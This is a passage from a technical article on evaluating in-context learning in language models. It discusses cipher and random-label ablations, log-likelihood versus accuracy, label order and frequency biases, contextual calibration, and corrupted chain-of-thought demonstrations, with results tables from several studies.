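| A dull plot. → negative | A kettle plot. → negative | A kettle plot. → negative |
| Dull and far too long. → negative | Kettle and far too long. → negative | Orchard and far too long. → negative |
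| The music is superb. → | The music is gravel. → | The music is velvet. → |

Under the consistent cipher, "gravel" has appeared twice with "positive", so the prompt contains the information needed to label the last line, but under the inconsistent cipher "velvet" is new and gives the model no information. If h is the original rule and c the cipher, the correct label for a disguised text x′ is h(c⁻¹(x′)). The inverse c⁻¹ exists only when the substitution is consistent.

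The subtraction matters because a model can answer some disguised items from the words left unchanged, and may recognise the task from those words or from the labels. Both kinds of help are available under either cipher, so they should largely cancel out. The difference in accuracy is an estimate of what the model learned about the substitutes from the prompt.

Fang and colleagues gave four base models 20 demonstrations per prompt. Two of the datasets contain film and product reviews. HellaSwag asks for the best of four endings to a passage, and WinoGrande asks which of two nouns fits a sentence. Each cell gives accuracy under the inconsistent cipher, then under the consistent one:

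| Dataset, share disguised | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2), 50% | 58.3 → 63.1 | 69.0 → 73.5 | 67.7 → 72.7 | 70.5 → 74.2 |
| Amazon reviews, 60% | 64.7 → 72.3 | 72.6 → 77.9 | 77.2 → 80.2 | 80.8 → 85.0 |
| HellaSwag, 30% | 29.7 → 31.9 | 52.8 → 62.3 | 25.9 → 26.1 | 37.1 → 36.6 |
| WinoGrande, 10% | 53.7 → 55.5 | 61.3 → 62.5 | 53.4 → 53.1 | 63.5 → 63.5 |

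All four models did better with the consistent cipher on both sets of reviews, by 3.0 to 7.6 points. Results on the other two datasets were mixed. Gemma 2 gained nothing on either, and OLMo's scores hardly changed. OLMo was close to chance (25% and 50%) on both, so it had little ability that a cipher could affect. Gemma 2 was well above chance, and on WinoGrande it could rely on the 90% of the vocabulary that the cipher left unchanged.

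For Llama 3.1 8B on the Amazon reviews, the difference grew from 4.7 points with 5 demonstrations to 10.1 with 50. It did not grow this way on HellaSwag or WinoGrande. An instruction-trained version of the model and the 70-billion-parameter version both showed differences about as large. The 70-billion-parameter result seems at odds with the strong effect of model size that Pan and colleagues and Wei and colleagues found with new labels, though the two kinds of test require a model to learn different things.

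Fang and colleagues argue that small differences don't imply weak learning, because a cipher makes any task harder. They also accept that nobody can separate learning from retrieval completely, since understanding any prompt takes some knowledge from training.

The difference may measure word matching rather than deciphering. Step 5 preferentially selects demonstrations that share a disguised word with the test item. Under the consistent cipher, the shared word looks the same in both places, so a model could use the input-label pairs simply by finding the demonstration containing "gravel" and copying its label, without connecting "gravel" to "superb". To look for deciphering, the team read off the words that Llama's intermediate layers ranked highly just before each disguised word. As the consistent substitutions accumulated, the model came to rank the substitute above the original. This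 is weak evidence of deciphering, because any word that keeps recurring in a text becomes more likely to occur again, and the inconsistent cipher seldom repeats a substitute.

### Strings, mazes and vending machines

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, took a definition from computational learning theory. A learner has learned a rule if, with high probability, its error is small on new data, including data from a different distribution than its examples. For small numbers ε and δ, the condition is

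P(error ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ, for every distribution of test inputs

On this definition, a model that handles short strings because its demonstrations were short, and fails on long ones, has not learned the rule.

The study tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine formal tasks, eight of them with yes-or-no answers, using 0 to 100 demonstrations. The inputs were strings, graphs and mazes, often in arbitrary symbols, which left the models little ordinary language to rely on. To detect memorised answers, de Wynter mislabelled 5% of the items, so a model that had learned the rule could score at most 95%.

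For six tasks, the table gives the best average over the models and the best score from three conventional methods: decision trees, nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

| Task | Language models | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|
| Does the string contain "abcabb"? | 94 | 87 |
| Does the binary string have an even number of zeros? | 80 | 95 |
| Is one string the reverse of the other? | 61 | 72 |
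| Do these stack operations give this result? | 73 | 72 |
| Is the vending machine's final balance right? | 81 | 84 |
| Do these moves lead out of the maze? | 63 | not tested |

The models did best with 50 to 100 demonstrations on most tasks, far more than a typical few-shot evaluation uses. Scores varied widely between tasks of similar formal difficulty, with a 31-point gap between searching for a substring and checking a path through a maze. When the models had to calculate the vending machine's balance themselves, they averaged 16% at best, and more demonstrations hardly helped.

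With more demonstrations, the models improved partly because they gave more answers in the right form. With two demonstrations and no instruction, they averaged 9% to 22% on five of the yes-or-no tasks, where guessing would give 50%. De Wynter scored unreadable answers, which were common in this condition, as wrong. A rise from 20% to 50% may therefore show only that the models had started to answer yes or no.

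De Wynter replaced the words of the instruction with random words. Accuracy started low, sometimes at zero, but with many demonstrations it came close to that of prompts with a proper instruction. The demonstrations must have made up for the missing instruction, either by teaching the models the rule or by indicating one they already knew. In another ablation, GPT-4o received only demonstrations with negative labels, and its average accuracy was at least as high as with the normal mix. This is surprising because Liu found that demonstrations with a single label bias models towards that label. Most of de Wynter's prompt types included a task description, which may have protected GPT-4o from this bias. The result also suggests that contrasts between positive and negative examples contributed little to GPT-4o's average score.

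Accuracy fell as the test items became less like the demonstrations, and the drop was about three times as steep when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning as when it contained only examples. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning in mathematical terms, but that it is not robust, because models pick up regularities in the prompt that don't carry over to other data.

The definition is strict. Conventional methods such as decision trees, which undoubtedly learn from their examples, also got worse on unfamiliar data, except on the zero-counting task. The direct comparison also favours these methods, because they trained on 2,000 examples while the language models saw at most 100. The study left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. De Wynter expects them to do better but to remain brittle.

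### Do recognition and learning use different parts of the model?

If recognition and learning are separate processes, it should be possible to disable one and leave the other working. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, a 2025 study by Yang, Cho and Inoue, did this with attention heads. The researchers scored each head on how far its output points towards the label words as a group, and on how strongly it favours the correct label over the wrong ones. Heads that score high on the first measure count as recognition heads, and those that score high on the second count as learning heads.

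They then switched off the top 3% of each kind of head in Llama 3 8B and averaged the results over seven datasets. Switching off the recognition heads cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy fell sharply too. When they switched off the learning heads instead, most answers were still valid labels, but accuracy fell by about 30%, to roughly the level of guessing among the labels.

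Replacing the labels with arbitrary ones such as "0" and "1" reversed the importance of the two groups of heads. Switching off the learning heads did as much damage as before, but switching off the recognition heads now did little, because the researchers had identified them using the original labels.

In the reverse experiment, the team recorded the heads' output on few-shot prompts and added it to the model's computation on prompts without demonstrations. The recognition heads' output brought accuracy up to the few-shot level, while the learning heads' output helped less. So on these familiar datasets, the model without demonstrations mainly lacked the label space. The learning heads' output helped more with writing a film review with a given sentiment, a task that has no fixed set of labels.

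These names suggest more than the studies measured. Pan and colleagues' task recognition includes applying the prior, so a model that only recognises tasks can still be accurate. In the study of attention heads, recognition means only identifying the label space. A "learning" head in that study is one that favours the correct label, which it could do using the word "superb" in the test item and the model's prior knowledge. The learning heads attend mostly to the test item rather than to the demonstrations. They are also important when the labels are "0" and "1", but this doesn't establish that they learn the mapping from the demonstrations, because the model has to judge the review's sentiment before it can choose either symbol.

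Gao and Gao's 2026 work on arbitrary labels is more direct evidence, because the heads they describe copy labels from matching demonstrations. They traced the same parts in one family of models from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. Some of these parts suppress the influence of word meaning, and do so more strongly in the models that follow flipped labels more. Wei and colleagues had found that only much larger models followed flipped labels, so the size at which this behaviour appears evidently depends on the model generation.

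### Tests on newer models

Researchers still use arbitrary labels as a standard test. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) relabels film reviews and news topics with words such as "foo", "bar", "baz" and "zap" to check whether removing some of a model's parameters harms its ability to learn from demonstrations.

*Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of illicit advertising detection, found that the effect of label meaning depended on the setting. In one comparison, inverted and abstract labels did poorly with few demonstrations but matched or slightly exceeded the original labels with more. In another, abstract labels improved on the zero-shot baseline but stayed well below the original labels at every number of demonstrations. An evaluator who tried only a few demonstrations in the first comparison would have concluded that the model could not learn the new labels.

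Demonstrations also override a model's priors more easily in some tasks than in others. Wang and colleagues found in 2026 that 16 demonstrations largely overrode vision-language models' priors about what a picture should show.

A model can have a prior even about a task that seems entirely new. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) altered the activations of Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B by either setting some values to zero (dropout) or adding random numbers (noise), and used demonstrations to teach the models to name the alteration. The researchers then swapped the two names, and repeated the comparison with control labels such as X and Y, for which neither assignment is more correct.

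Qwen3-32B learned better with the correct names than with the names swapped, and the control labels showed no such advantage. It could already tell the two categories apart above chance without demonstrations. Gemma 4 31B showed the same pattern much more weakly, and the researchers suggest that its demonstrations may have exposed a prior too weak to affect its zero-shot answers. A model that scores at chance zero-shot may therefore still have a prior, which comparing both label assignments can reveal.

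## When does an accuracy comparison mislead?

Accuracy measures how often the model ranks the correct label first, but not by what margin. Two prompts can therefore produce the same accuracy even if the model used the labels in only one of them. Accuracy can also fall with a corrupted prompt even if the model learned nothing from the original, because the corrupted prompt can mislead it.

### Confidence can fall while every answer stays the same

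Suppose a model judges four film reviews after a prompt with gold labels, and gives these invented probabilities:

| Review | Gold label | P(positive) | Answer | P(gold label) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cast is superb. | positive | 95% | positive | 95% |
| I fell asleep twice. | negative | 10% | negative | 90% |
| A joy throughout. | positive | 90% | positive | 90% |
| Better than I feared. | positive | 40% | negative | 40% |

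After a prompt with random labels, it gives these:

| Review | Gold label | P(positive) | Answer | P(gold label) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cast is superb. | positive | 60% | positive | 60% |
| I fell asleep twice. | negative | 45% | negative | 55% |
| A joy throughout. | positive | 65% | positive | 65% |
| Better than I feared. | positive | 45% | negative | 45% |

All four answers are the same, so accuracy is 75% in both cases. Two other measures detect the change. The average log-likelihood uses the probability of each gold label:

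(1/N) × sum over i of log P(yᵢ | prompt, xᵢ)

In natural logarithms, it falls from −0.29 to −0.58, and a model that always answered 50–50 would score −0.69. Entropy, the measure of uncertainty, doesn't depend on the gold labels:

−(sum over y of P(y) log P(y))

Its average rises from 0.38 to 0.67, close to the two-label maximum of 0.69.

Kossen and colleagues found this pattern in real models. On nine classification tasks, they replaced the labels in the prompt with labels drawn at random from the task's training set, and averaged the results over 500 sets of demonstrations. On film reviews, random labels worsened the log-likelihood and entropy of the Falcon models, but only Falcon 40B lost much accuracy. The log-likelihood of Falcon 7B was 0.20 lower with random labels, which means that the geometric mean of the gold label's probability over items fell to about 82% of its former value. In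 the LLaMA models, accuracy fell more often, sometimes to the level of guessing.

They gave four reasons why Min and colleagues had seen so little effect in 2022:

- The earlier study measured only the final answers and not the probabilities behind them.
- It used 16 demonstrations, and the harm from random labels grows as the prompt gets longer.
- Only one of its models, GPT-3, had more than 20 billion parameters, and larger models react more to random labels.
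- On some tasks its models may have been close to guessing, which left little accuracy to lose.

The second reason is weaker than the others, because Min and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations in one experiment, and the drop did not grow as the number increased. The first reason limits what their accuracy figures can support, even if the figures are right, because a model whose confidence depends on the labels is using those labels in some way.

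A lower log-likelihood doesn't prove that the model learned the mapping from the gold prompt, though. A model that could already do the task might become less certain because many of the labels are wrong. Kossen and colleagues also suggest that a capable model might detect that the labels are random and imitate them.

### A strong prior can make the labels redundant

In the earlier two-rule sketch, a strong prior settled the answer whether the labels were correct or random. Taking the logarithm of the odds turns the sketch's multiplications into sums, which makes it easy to add abstract labels to the comparison. Suppose that the model's prior contributes 3 in favour of the correct answer to some review, and that a set of gold labels contributes 1:

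| Labels in the prompt | From the prior | From the labels | P(correct answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real words, gold | 3 | 1 | 98% |
| Real words, random | 3 | 0 | 95% |
| Real words, flipped | 3 | −1 | 88% |
| Abstract symbols, consistent | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| Abstract symbols, random | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The model is equally sensitive to the labels in all five rows. With real words, it answers correctly even when all the labels are flipped. With abstract symbols, the labels determine its answer. Unchanged accuracy on a familiar task therefore shows only that the model didn't need correct labels for that task.

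For example, random labels barely changed Falcon 7B's accuracy on film reviews, but the model did better than guessing on Kossen and colleagues' private-message task, where it had to rely on the labels.

### Scores near chance or near the ceiling

A guessing model has little accuracy to lose, so Kossen and colleagues excluded every case in which a model with gold labels did not clearly beat a baseline that uses only label frequencies. For accuracy, this baseline always predicts the most common label. If 80% of the items share one label, the baseline scores 80%, so a model with 80% accuracy does no better than the baseline, even though it looks far better than a coin toss.

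The smaller models struggled to beat this baseline on pairs of medical questions, paraphrases, natural language inference (RTE) and pronoun reference (WNLI). The table gives the loss of log-likelihood under random labels for two sizes of LLaMA-2:

| Task | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| News topics (AG News) | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Medical question pairs | 0.03 | 0.29 |
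| Inference (RTE) | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Pronoun reference (WNLI) | 0.02 | 0.18 |

On the last three tasks, the labels seem to make almost no difference to the smaller model, but they do affect the larger one. Averaging across tasks hides this. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 0.24 on average over all nine tasks, but 0.42 over the five on which models of its size could generally beat guessing.

When accuracy is near its ceiling, a control can still show that a bad prompt lowers it, but the gain from a good prompt is too small to attribute to any part of that prompt. Harder test items would leave more room for improvement. Log-likelihood can also help. When Kossen and colleagues added film reviews to the prompt, the Falcon models' log-likelihood kept improving after accuracy had levelled off.

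### Random labels are not a neutral control

In a two-label task, half of the random labels are correct on average, but a single prompt can be far from that average. With 16 demonstrations, the chance that 12 or more labels are correct is

(1,820 + 560 + 120 + 16 + 1) / 2¹⁶ = 2,517 / 65,536 ≈ 3.8%

where the numbers in the bracket count the ways to get 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16 labels right. The chance that 12 or more are wrong is the same. So about one random prompt in 13 is either mostly correct or mostly flipped.

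Short prompts vary more. With four demonstrations, a random-label control gives every demonstration the same label one time in eight. An evaluator who averages over five such prompts has a 49% chance of including at least one of these. Shuffling the gold labels avoids this problem, but two "positive" and two "negative" labels have only six possible orders, so one shuffle in six restores the gold prompt.

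The number of classes also matters, because random labels are correct only a quarter of the time when there are four. In his study of prompts whose demonstrations all have the same label, Liu also tested random labels on three models in a task with four animals. Replacing balanced, correct labels with random ones lowered accuracy from 78% to 73% in Llama-3.2-1B, from 78% to 46% in Pythia-1B and from 92% to 45% in Qwen3-8B. Only the Llama result fits the claim that random labels barely reduce accuracy.

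### Label frequency and order

Randomizing the labels also changes how often each label appears and which one comes last, and both can shift a model's answers. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) tested GPT-3, mostly the version with 2.7 billion parameters, and found that it favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt and labels near its end. After three positive reviews followed by a negative one, it answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time, so the last label outweighed the majority.

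This can distort a control, as in the film-review prompt with four demonstrations. Its gold labels alternate between "positive" and "negative", but its random labels run positive, positive, negative, negative. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 was strongly biased toward "negative" after this sequence. A model with that bias could classify "The cast is superb" correctly with the gold prompt and wrongly with the random one, even if its answers did not depend on which label went with which review.

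The order of the demonstrations affects accuracy even when every label is correct. With one pair of film reviews as demonstrations, GPT-3 scored 88.5% when the negative review came first and 51.3% when the positive review came first. With four demonstrations, changing only their order could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reports similar swings in models of every size tested, and an order that worked well for one model did not carry over to another.

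Newer models seem less sensitive to the choice and order of demonstrations, but both still affect accuracy. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, took ten sets of demonstrations for each dataset and ran each set in ten random orders. They tested open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5 nano. On average, accuracy varied by a standard deviation of 2.0 points when the order changed and 2.3 points when the demonstrations changed. For GPT-5 nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of demonstrations, at 2.3 points against 2.0.

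Random labels lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on average in the classification tasks of the 2022 study, which is about the size of these order effects. That average covers many datasets and several sets of demonstrations, so order is unlikely to explain the drop. But on a single dataset, a difference of 2 or 3 points between one prompt with gold labels and one with random labels could easily come from order alone.

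Tuning the order of the demonstrations with gold labels and then reusing that order with random labels makes the comparison less fair, because it gives the gold prompt an advantage that doesn't come from its labels. For classification, Li and colleagues tried 128 orders on a separate set of labelled items and chose the best, which came within about 1% of the best possible accuracy on the test.

The label of a single demonstration can shift a model's answers, even though there is no order to vary. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* compared the mix of labels a model predicted with the true mix, using total variation distance, which is the share of predictions that would have to change class for the two to match. On MNLI, which has three equally common labels, Llama 3.2 3B had a distance of 0.26 without demonstrations, 0.28 with one labelled "entailment", and 0.61 with one labelled "neutral".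 A model that always gave the same answer would score 0.67. The demonstration's label had no significant effect on Mistral 7B on any of the three datasets tested.

### One label throughout

The extreme case is a prompt in which every demonstration has the same label. After eight "cat" labels, four of Liu's six models identified no dogs at all, and the best identified 12% of them. Three of these models showed the same pattern in tests on sentiment, temperature and size.

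The number of repeated labels affected accuracy, and in Qwen3-8B the eighth repeat had the largest effect. The model still identified 42% of the dogs when seven of the eight labels were "cat", but none when all eight were. The effect of an exception depended on its position: one correctly labelled dog just before the test item raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while the same example at the start of the prompt had no effect.

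The models also gave much of their probability to nonsense labels. When all the demonstrations had the label "foo", the models gave that word more than 92%. In the test with five different nonsense words, they gave those words a combined 42% to 67%.

Liu's own results with four animals suggest that he goes too far in concluding that models treat the labels in a prompt as a complete list of possible answers. When "dog" was the only animal missing from the labels, Pythia-1B identified only 1% of the dogs, but Llama-3.2-1B identified 44% and Qwen3-8B 46%. In *Mechanism of Task-Oriented Information Removal in In-Context Learning*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) also found that accuracy fell when the correct label was left out of the demonstrations but stayed well above the zero-shot level.

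Zero-shot accuracy was easy to beat because Cho and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the model generated the exact label, without restricting its output to the possible labels. Without demonstrations, a model might continue "Donald Trump, label:" with "President" when the expected answer was "Male", so its accuracy was near zero.

The fixation study has other limits. Its largest models had 8 billion parameters, and only one model family reached that size. Each task had ten test items per class, which Liu reused with 10 to 20 random seeds. Liu scored only the class that the repeated label did not name, so the low scores show a strong bias towards one answer rather than a loss of all ability. All but two of the models were base models. The two instruction-trained models showed large effects with plain prompts, but the usual chat format reduced the effect to 18 points in one and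 reversed it in the other.

### A drop doesn't show that the original prompt taught the model

A drop in accuracy after corrupting a prompt doesn't show that the model had learned the task from the intact prompt. In Liu's experiment, Pythia-1B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-8B scored 90% to 100% on these tasks without any demonstrations. They could already distinguish a dog from a cat, so when the one-label prompt took their accuracy to zero, it could not have removed something they had learned from a correct prompt.

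Liu also read off the answer that each layer of Llama-3.2-1B favoured. In the middle layers, the correct animal was ahead almost every time, even after the one-label prompt, but later layers replaced it with the repeated label. Such readings are rough, but he also copied activations from a run with balanced labels into the failing run. Copying them at five of the sixteen layers restored 89% of the lost probability. The model had apparently computed the correct answer before its later layers overrode it.

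Comparing both prompts with the zero-shot baseline helps to separate lost help from added harm:

gold − corrupted = (gold − zero-shot) + (zero-shot − corrupted)

The first bracket is the few-shot gain. The second is positive when the corrupted prompt does worse than no demonstrations. In Yoo and colleagues' results for GPT-J on film reviews, accuracy drops by 36.7 points, of which 14.8 are the lost few-shot gain and 21.9 are a further fall below the score with no demonstrations.

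The drop in accuracy from the gold prompt to the corrupted one can't be divided exactly into lost help and added harm, because a corrupted prompt can help and harm at the same time. It may show the model which answers are allowed while misleading it about when to use them. The gap between the baseline and the corrupted score then understates the harm. But if the corrupted score is below the baseline, losing what the gold prompt contributed can't explain the whole drop.

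### What calibration removes

Some of the effects of label frequency and order are a constant bias towards one answer. In one of Zhao and colleagues' prompts, GPT-3 gave nearly every review a high probability of being positive, so it made many mistakes when the threshold for answering "positive" was 50%. With the threshold moved to 68%, it was right 94% of the time, which shows that it could distinguish positive reviews from negative ones despite the bias.

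Their remedy, contextual calibration, estimates this push without any labelled data:

1. Keep the demonstrations and replace the test item with text that has no content, such as "N/A".
2. Record the model's probability for each label, p₀(y).
3. For a real test item, divide each label's probability by the corresponding p₀(y).
4. Choose the label with the highest result.

In their example, "N/A" gets 61.8% for "positive" and 38.2% for "negative". If a real review gets 58% and 42%, the uncalibrated answer is "positive". After calibration, the scores are 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94 for "positive" and 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10 for "negative", so the answer changes to "negative".

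With four demonstrations, calibration raised the smaller GPT-3 model's average accuracy on film reviews from 59.1% to 79.9%. The largest model had less bias to remove and improved only from 93.6% to 94.3%. In most cases, calibration also made scores vary less across different sets of demonstrations. The bias depends on the examples and their order, so in an ablation the evaluator has to repeat the "N/A" step for every variant of the prompt. A correction calculated with the gold labels won't be right for a prompt with random labels.

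If a difference between gold and random labels disappears after calibration, it probably came from a general preference for one label. If it remains, label frequency and order become less likely explanations. Calibration can only correct biases that the model also shows on empty text. Liu applied it to Pythia-1B on three tasks where one-label prompts had given 0% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 100% on arithmetic and 60% on cats and dogs, but stayed at 0% on a task about negation.

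The method also assumes that the model should favour no label when the input is "N/A". This suits a test with equally common labels. But if most items share one label, a model that has learned from the demonstrations to favour that label is partly right, and calibration removes the benefit. Accuracy also depends on the choice of empty text. With one demonstration, Zhao and colleagues measured 69.1% accuracy on film reviews using "the" and 79.4% using "the man".

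Calibration has another meaning in statistics: how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right on 90% of the answers it gives a probability of 90%. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) found that adding demonstrations usually raised accuracy but did little to improve this match. On a dataset about when a model should call an outside tool, the mismatch grew while accuracy stayed the same.

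Removing a model's preference for one label doesn't necessarily correct its confidence. Dhar and colleagues tested a method that estimates such preferences from the demonstrations and adjusts the probabilities to offset them. With randomly chosen demonstrations, the method increased Phi-4-mini's average calibration error from 25.7% to 27.8%.

An ablation that lowers a model's confidence can improve its probabilities. Suppose a model is right on 75% of items in a two-label task and assigns 95% probability to each answer it chooses. Its average log-likelihood is 0.75 × log 0.95 + 0.25 × log 0.05 = −0.79, which is worse than assigning 50% to each label. If randomizing the demonstrations' labels lowers its confidence to 75% without changing any answer, the log-likelihood improves to −0.56. Entropy would show only that the model had become less certain, so an evaluator also needs the log-likelihood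 to tell whether its probabilities got worse.

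## What do corrupted worked solutions show about reasoning tests?

In a test of arithmetic or logic, the demonstrations often show the steps that lead to the answer as well as the answer itself. Researchers call these chain-of-thought demonstrations. Each contains a question x, a written solution C and an answer y, and the model writes a solution C′ of its own before its answer y′:

(x₁, C₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, Cₖ, yₖ), x → C′, y′

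*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) introduced the method and included an ablation. Demonstrations with only the equation did better than those with only the answer, but worse than those with full solutions. Later experiments damaged the solutions in other ways to test whether models learn reasoning from them.

### Why random labels don't carry over

A random label for a film review is one of two allowed answers, so it is right half the time. The answer to a word problem can be any number, so a random one is almost certainly wrong, and guessing scores about zero. Word problems also have no obvious opposite rule to teach, so researchers can't use a below-chance score to detect that a model has followed the demonstrations.

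A worked solution has many properties, including its numbers, operations, step order and topic. Replacing it with random text would remove all of them at once, so the researcher has to choose which to corrupt. The steps and the answer can also be wrong separately, since bad reasoning can end in the right number.

Open-ended outputs such as summaries and transcripts raise the same difficulty. Swapping them between demonstrations preserves their style but can obscure what the task is, as happened with the shuffled transcripts in the audio experiments. Mao and colleagues limit their survey to classification partly because its metrics are clear.

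### One problem and eight solutions

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, separated a solution's numbers from its wording and damaged each in two ways. They put the parts in the wrong order or took them from elsewhere. They also wrote solutions whose steps don't justify the answer. One of their problems runs roughly as follows: Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. How many are left? These are shortened versions of its solutions:

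| Version | Solution | Answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Leah had 32 and her sister 42, so 32 + 42 = 74 in all. They ate 35, which left 74 − 35 = 39. | 39 |
| Invalid steps | Her sister had 42 − 32 = 10 more than Leah. They ate 35, and 10 + 35 = 45, so 45 − 6 = 39 were left. | 39 |
| Numbers out of order | Leah had 32 + 42 = 74 and her sister 32, so 74 − 35 = 39 in all. They ate 35, which left 42. | 39 |
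| Numbers from elsewhere | Leah had 19 and her sister 31, so 19 + 31 = 50 in all. They ate 29, which left 50 − 29 = 21. | 21 |
| Wording out of order | They ate 32, which left 42. Leah had 32 + 42 = 74 and her sister 35, so 74 − 35 = 39 in all. | 39 |
| Wording from elsewhere | Patricia will cut off 32 inches of hair and keep 42, so it must reach 32 + 42 = 74. It is 35 now, so it must grow 74 − 35 = 39. | 39 |
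| Both out of order | They ate 32 + 42 = 74, which left 32. Leah had 74 − 35 = 39 and her sister 35, so 42 in all. | 39 |
| Both from elsewhere | Patricia will cut off 19 inches of hair and keep 31, so it must reach 19 + 31 = 50. It is 29 now, so it must grow 50 − 29 = 21. | 21 |

The last version is in effect a solution to another problem.

### What the corruptions did to the models of 2022

The three best-known corruption experiments date from 2022 and 2023 and used models that are now several generations old. Their designs are useful, but their scores are weak evidence about current models.

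Wang and colleagues tested 800 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using eight demonstrations. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The demonstrations in the first row showed answers without any steps.

| Demonstrations | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 21.8 |
| Valid | 48.5 | 54.5 | 37.0 | 63.8 |
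| Invalid steps | 39.5 | 51.5 | 31.8 | 64.4 |
| Numbers out of order | 35.8 | 50.4 | 33.5 | 65.8 |
| Numbers from elsewhere | 27.5 | 47.2 | 21.2 | 64.6 |
| Wording out of order | 25.8 | 41.9 | 21.9 | 63.9 |
| Wording from elsewhere | 32.8 | 51.8 | 20.4 | 64.9 |
| Both out of order | 23.1 | 31.0 | 24.1 | 64.2 |
| Both from elsewhere | 11.0 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 64.5 |

Wang and colleagues report that demonstrations with invalid steps preserve over 80–90% of the performance on various measures. On GSM8K, text-davinci-002 scored 39.5 with invalid steps, which is 81% of the 48.5 it scored with valid ones. But it scored 15.4 when the demonstrations gave only answers, so the invalid steps kept 24.1 points of the 33.1-point gain from valid steps, or 73%.

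When the model reached the right answer after invalid demonstrations, its own steps were almost always valid, so it was not imitating the bad logic. Wang and colleagues concluded that it learned little about reasoning from the prompt. In their view, it could already reason, and the demonstrations mainly showed it that a solution should go step by step, in order, and stay relevant to the question.

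Scores fell most when the demonstrations paired each question with a solution to a different problem. With these demonstrations, text-davinci-002 scored lower than it did with demonstrations that gave only answers. The team read 20 of its replies and found that 15 were about something irrelevant, often a common topic such as cats and dogs. The model had learned from the prompt to write solutions unrelated to the question, so its low score reflects the prompt's misleading effect as well as the loss of useful worked solutions. Wrong answers in the demonstrations may also have lowered the score, because taking a solution's numbers from another problem changes its final answer.

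Flan-PaLM gained about 42 points over answer-only demonstrations when it was shown any kind of worked solution, even an unrelated one about Patricia's hair. Its training had included worked solutions for arithmetic, so it apparently only needed to be prompted to write steps. Models tend to answer at once after seeing answer-only demonstrations, so the gain over that baseline partly measures whether the model writes out any working.

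Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, divided solutions into symbols, such as numbers and names, patterns, such as equations, and the remaining text. They tested four tasks: GSM8K, judging whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible, calculating dates, and sorting numbers. The figures are the percentages that PaLM, in its 62-billion-parameter version, solved:

| Change to the solutions | Maths | Sports | Dates | Sorting |
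|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 10.1 | 71.1 | 31.6 | 46.0 |
| Intact solutions | 27.4 | 93.7 | 45.2 | 60.6 |
| Placeholders for symbols | 25.7 | 92.1 | 37.4 | 61.8 |
| Wrong patterns | 24.4 | 46.0 | 44.8 | 64.8 |
| Patterns removed | 21.5 | 79.0 | 34.2 | 45.0 |
| Patterns only | 10.0 | 74.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |
| Different people and objects | 16.6 | 69.2 | – | – |

Wrong equations, such as 5 + 3 = 7, kept 83% of the gain in maths, where PaLM could still do the arithmetic itself. Wrong patterns were very harmful only in the sports task. Each solution in that task names the athlete's sport and the activity's sport, and the sentence is plausible if they match, so writing "soccer" for "basketball" breaks the link between the steps and the answer.

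Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh inferred that the steps show a model what to put in its output more than how to solve the problem. They also called patterns necessary, although removing the equations from the maths demonstrations preserved two thirds of the gain. Wang and colleagues objected that most of the altered solutions were still correct, because the questions had changed to match. If the question says that Shawn has α toys, a solution that uses α is sound algebra. Such a test shows that the particular numbers don't matter, but not whether the reasoning has to be valid.

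Critics also said this early work covered too few tasks, and that those tasks were easy. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, therefore used the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, which were chosen for their difficulty. They gave Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, three demonstrations per task, with invalid reasoning but right answers. One solution, for example, simplified a logical expression by claiming that English forbids multiple negatives.

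On average, valid solutions worked best, invalid ones did slightly worse, and both did better than answers alone. Codex almost always produced an answer with every type of prompt, so missing answers can't explain the result. The team also found mistakes in the standard demonstrations for at least three tasks. One demonstration changed −41 to −61 partway through but still gave 123 as the product of −61 and −3.

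Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the gain came mainly from some property of the prompts other than valid reasoning. But they tested only one model, and the ranking of the prompts varied from task to task. Their invalid solutions could also contain useful material. For example, the one about multiple negatives began by correctly describing the order of operations.

### Do worked examples still help?

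Many newer models write out their reasoning when instructed to. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested whether demonstrations add anything to such an instruction. They used instruction-trained models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box.

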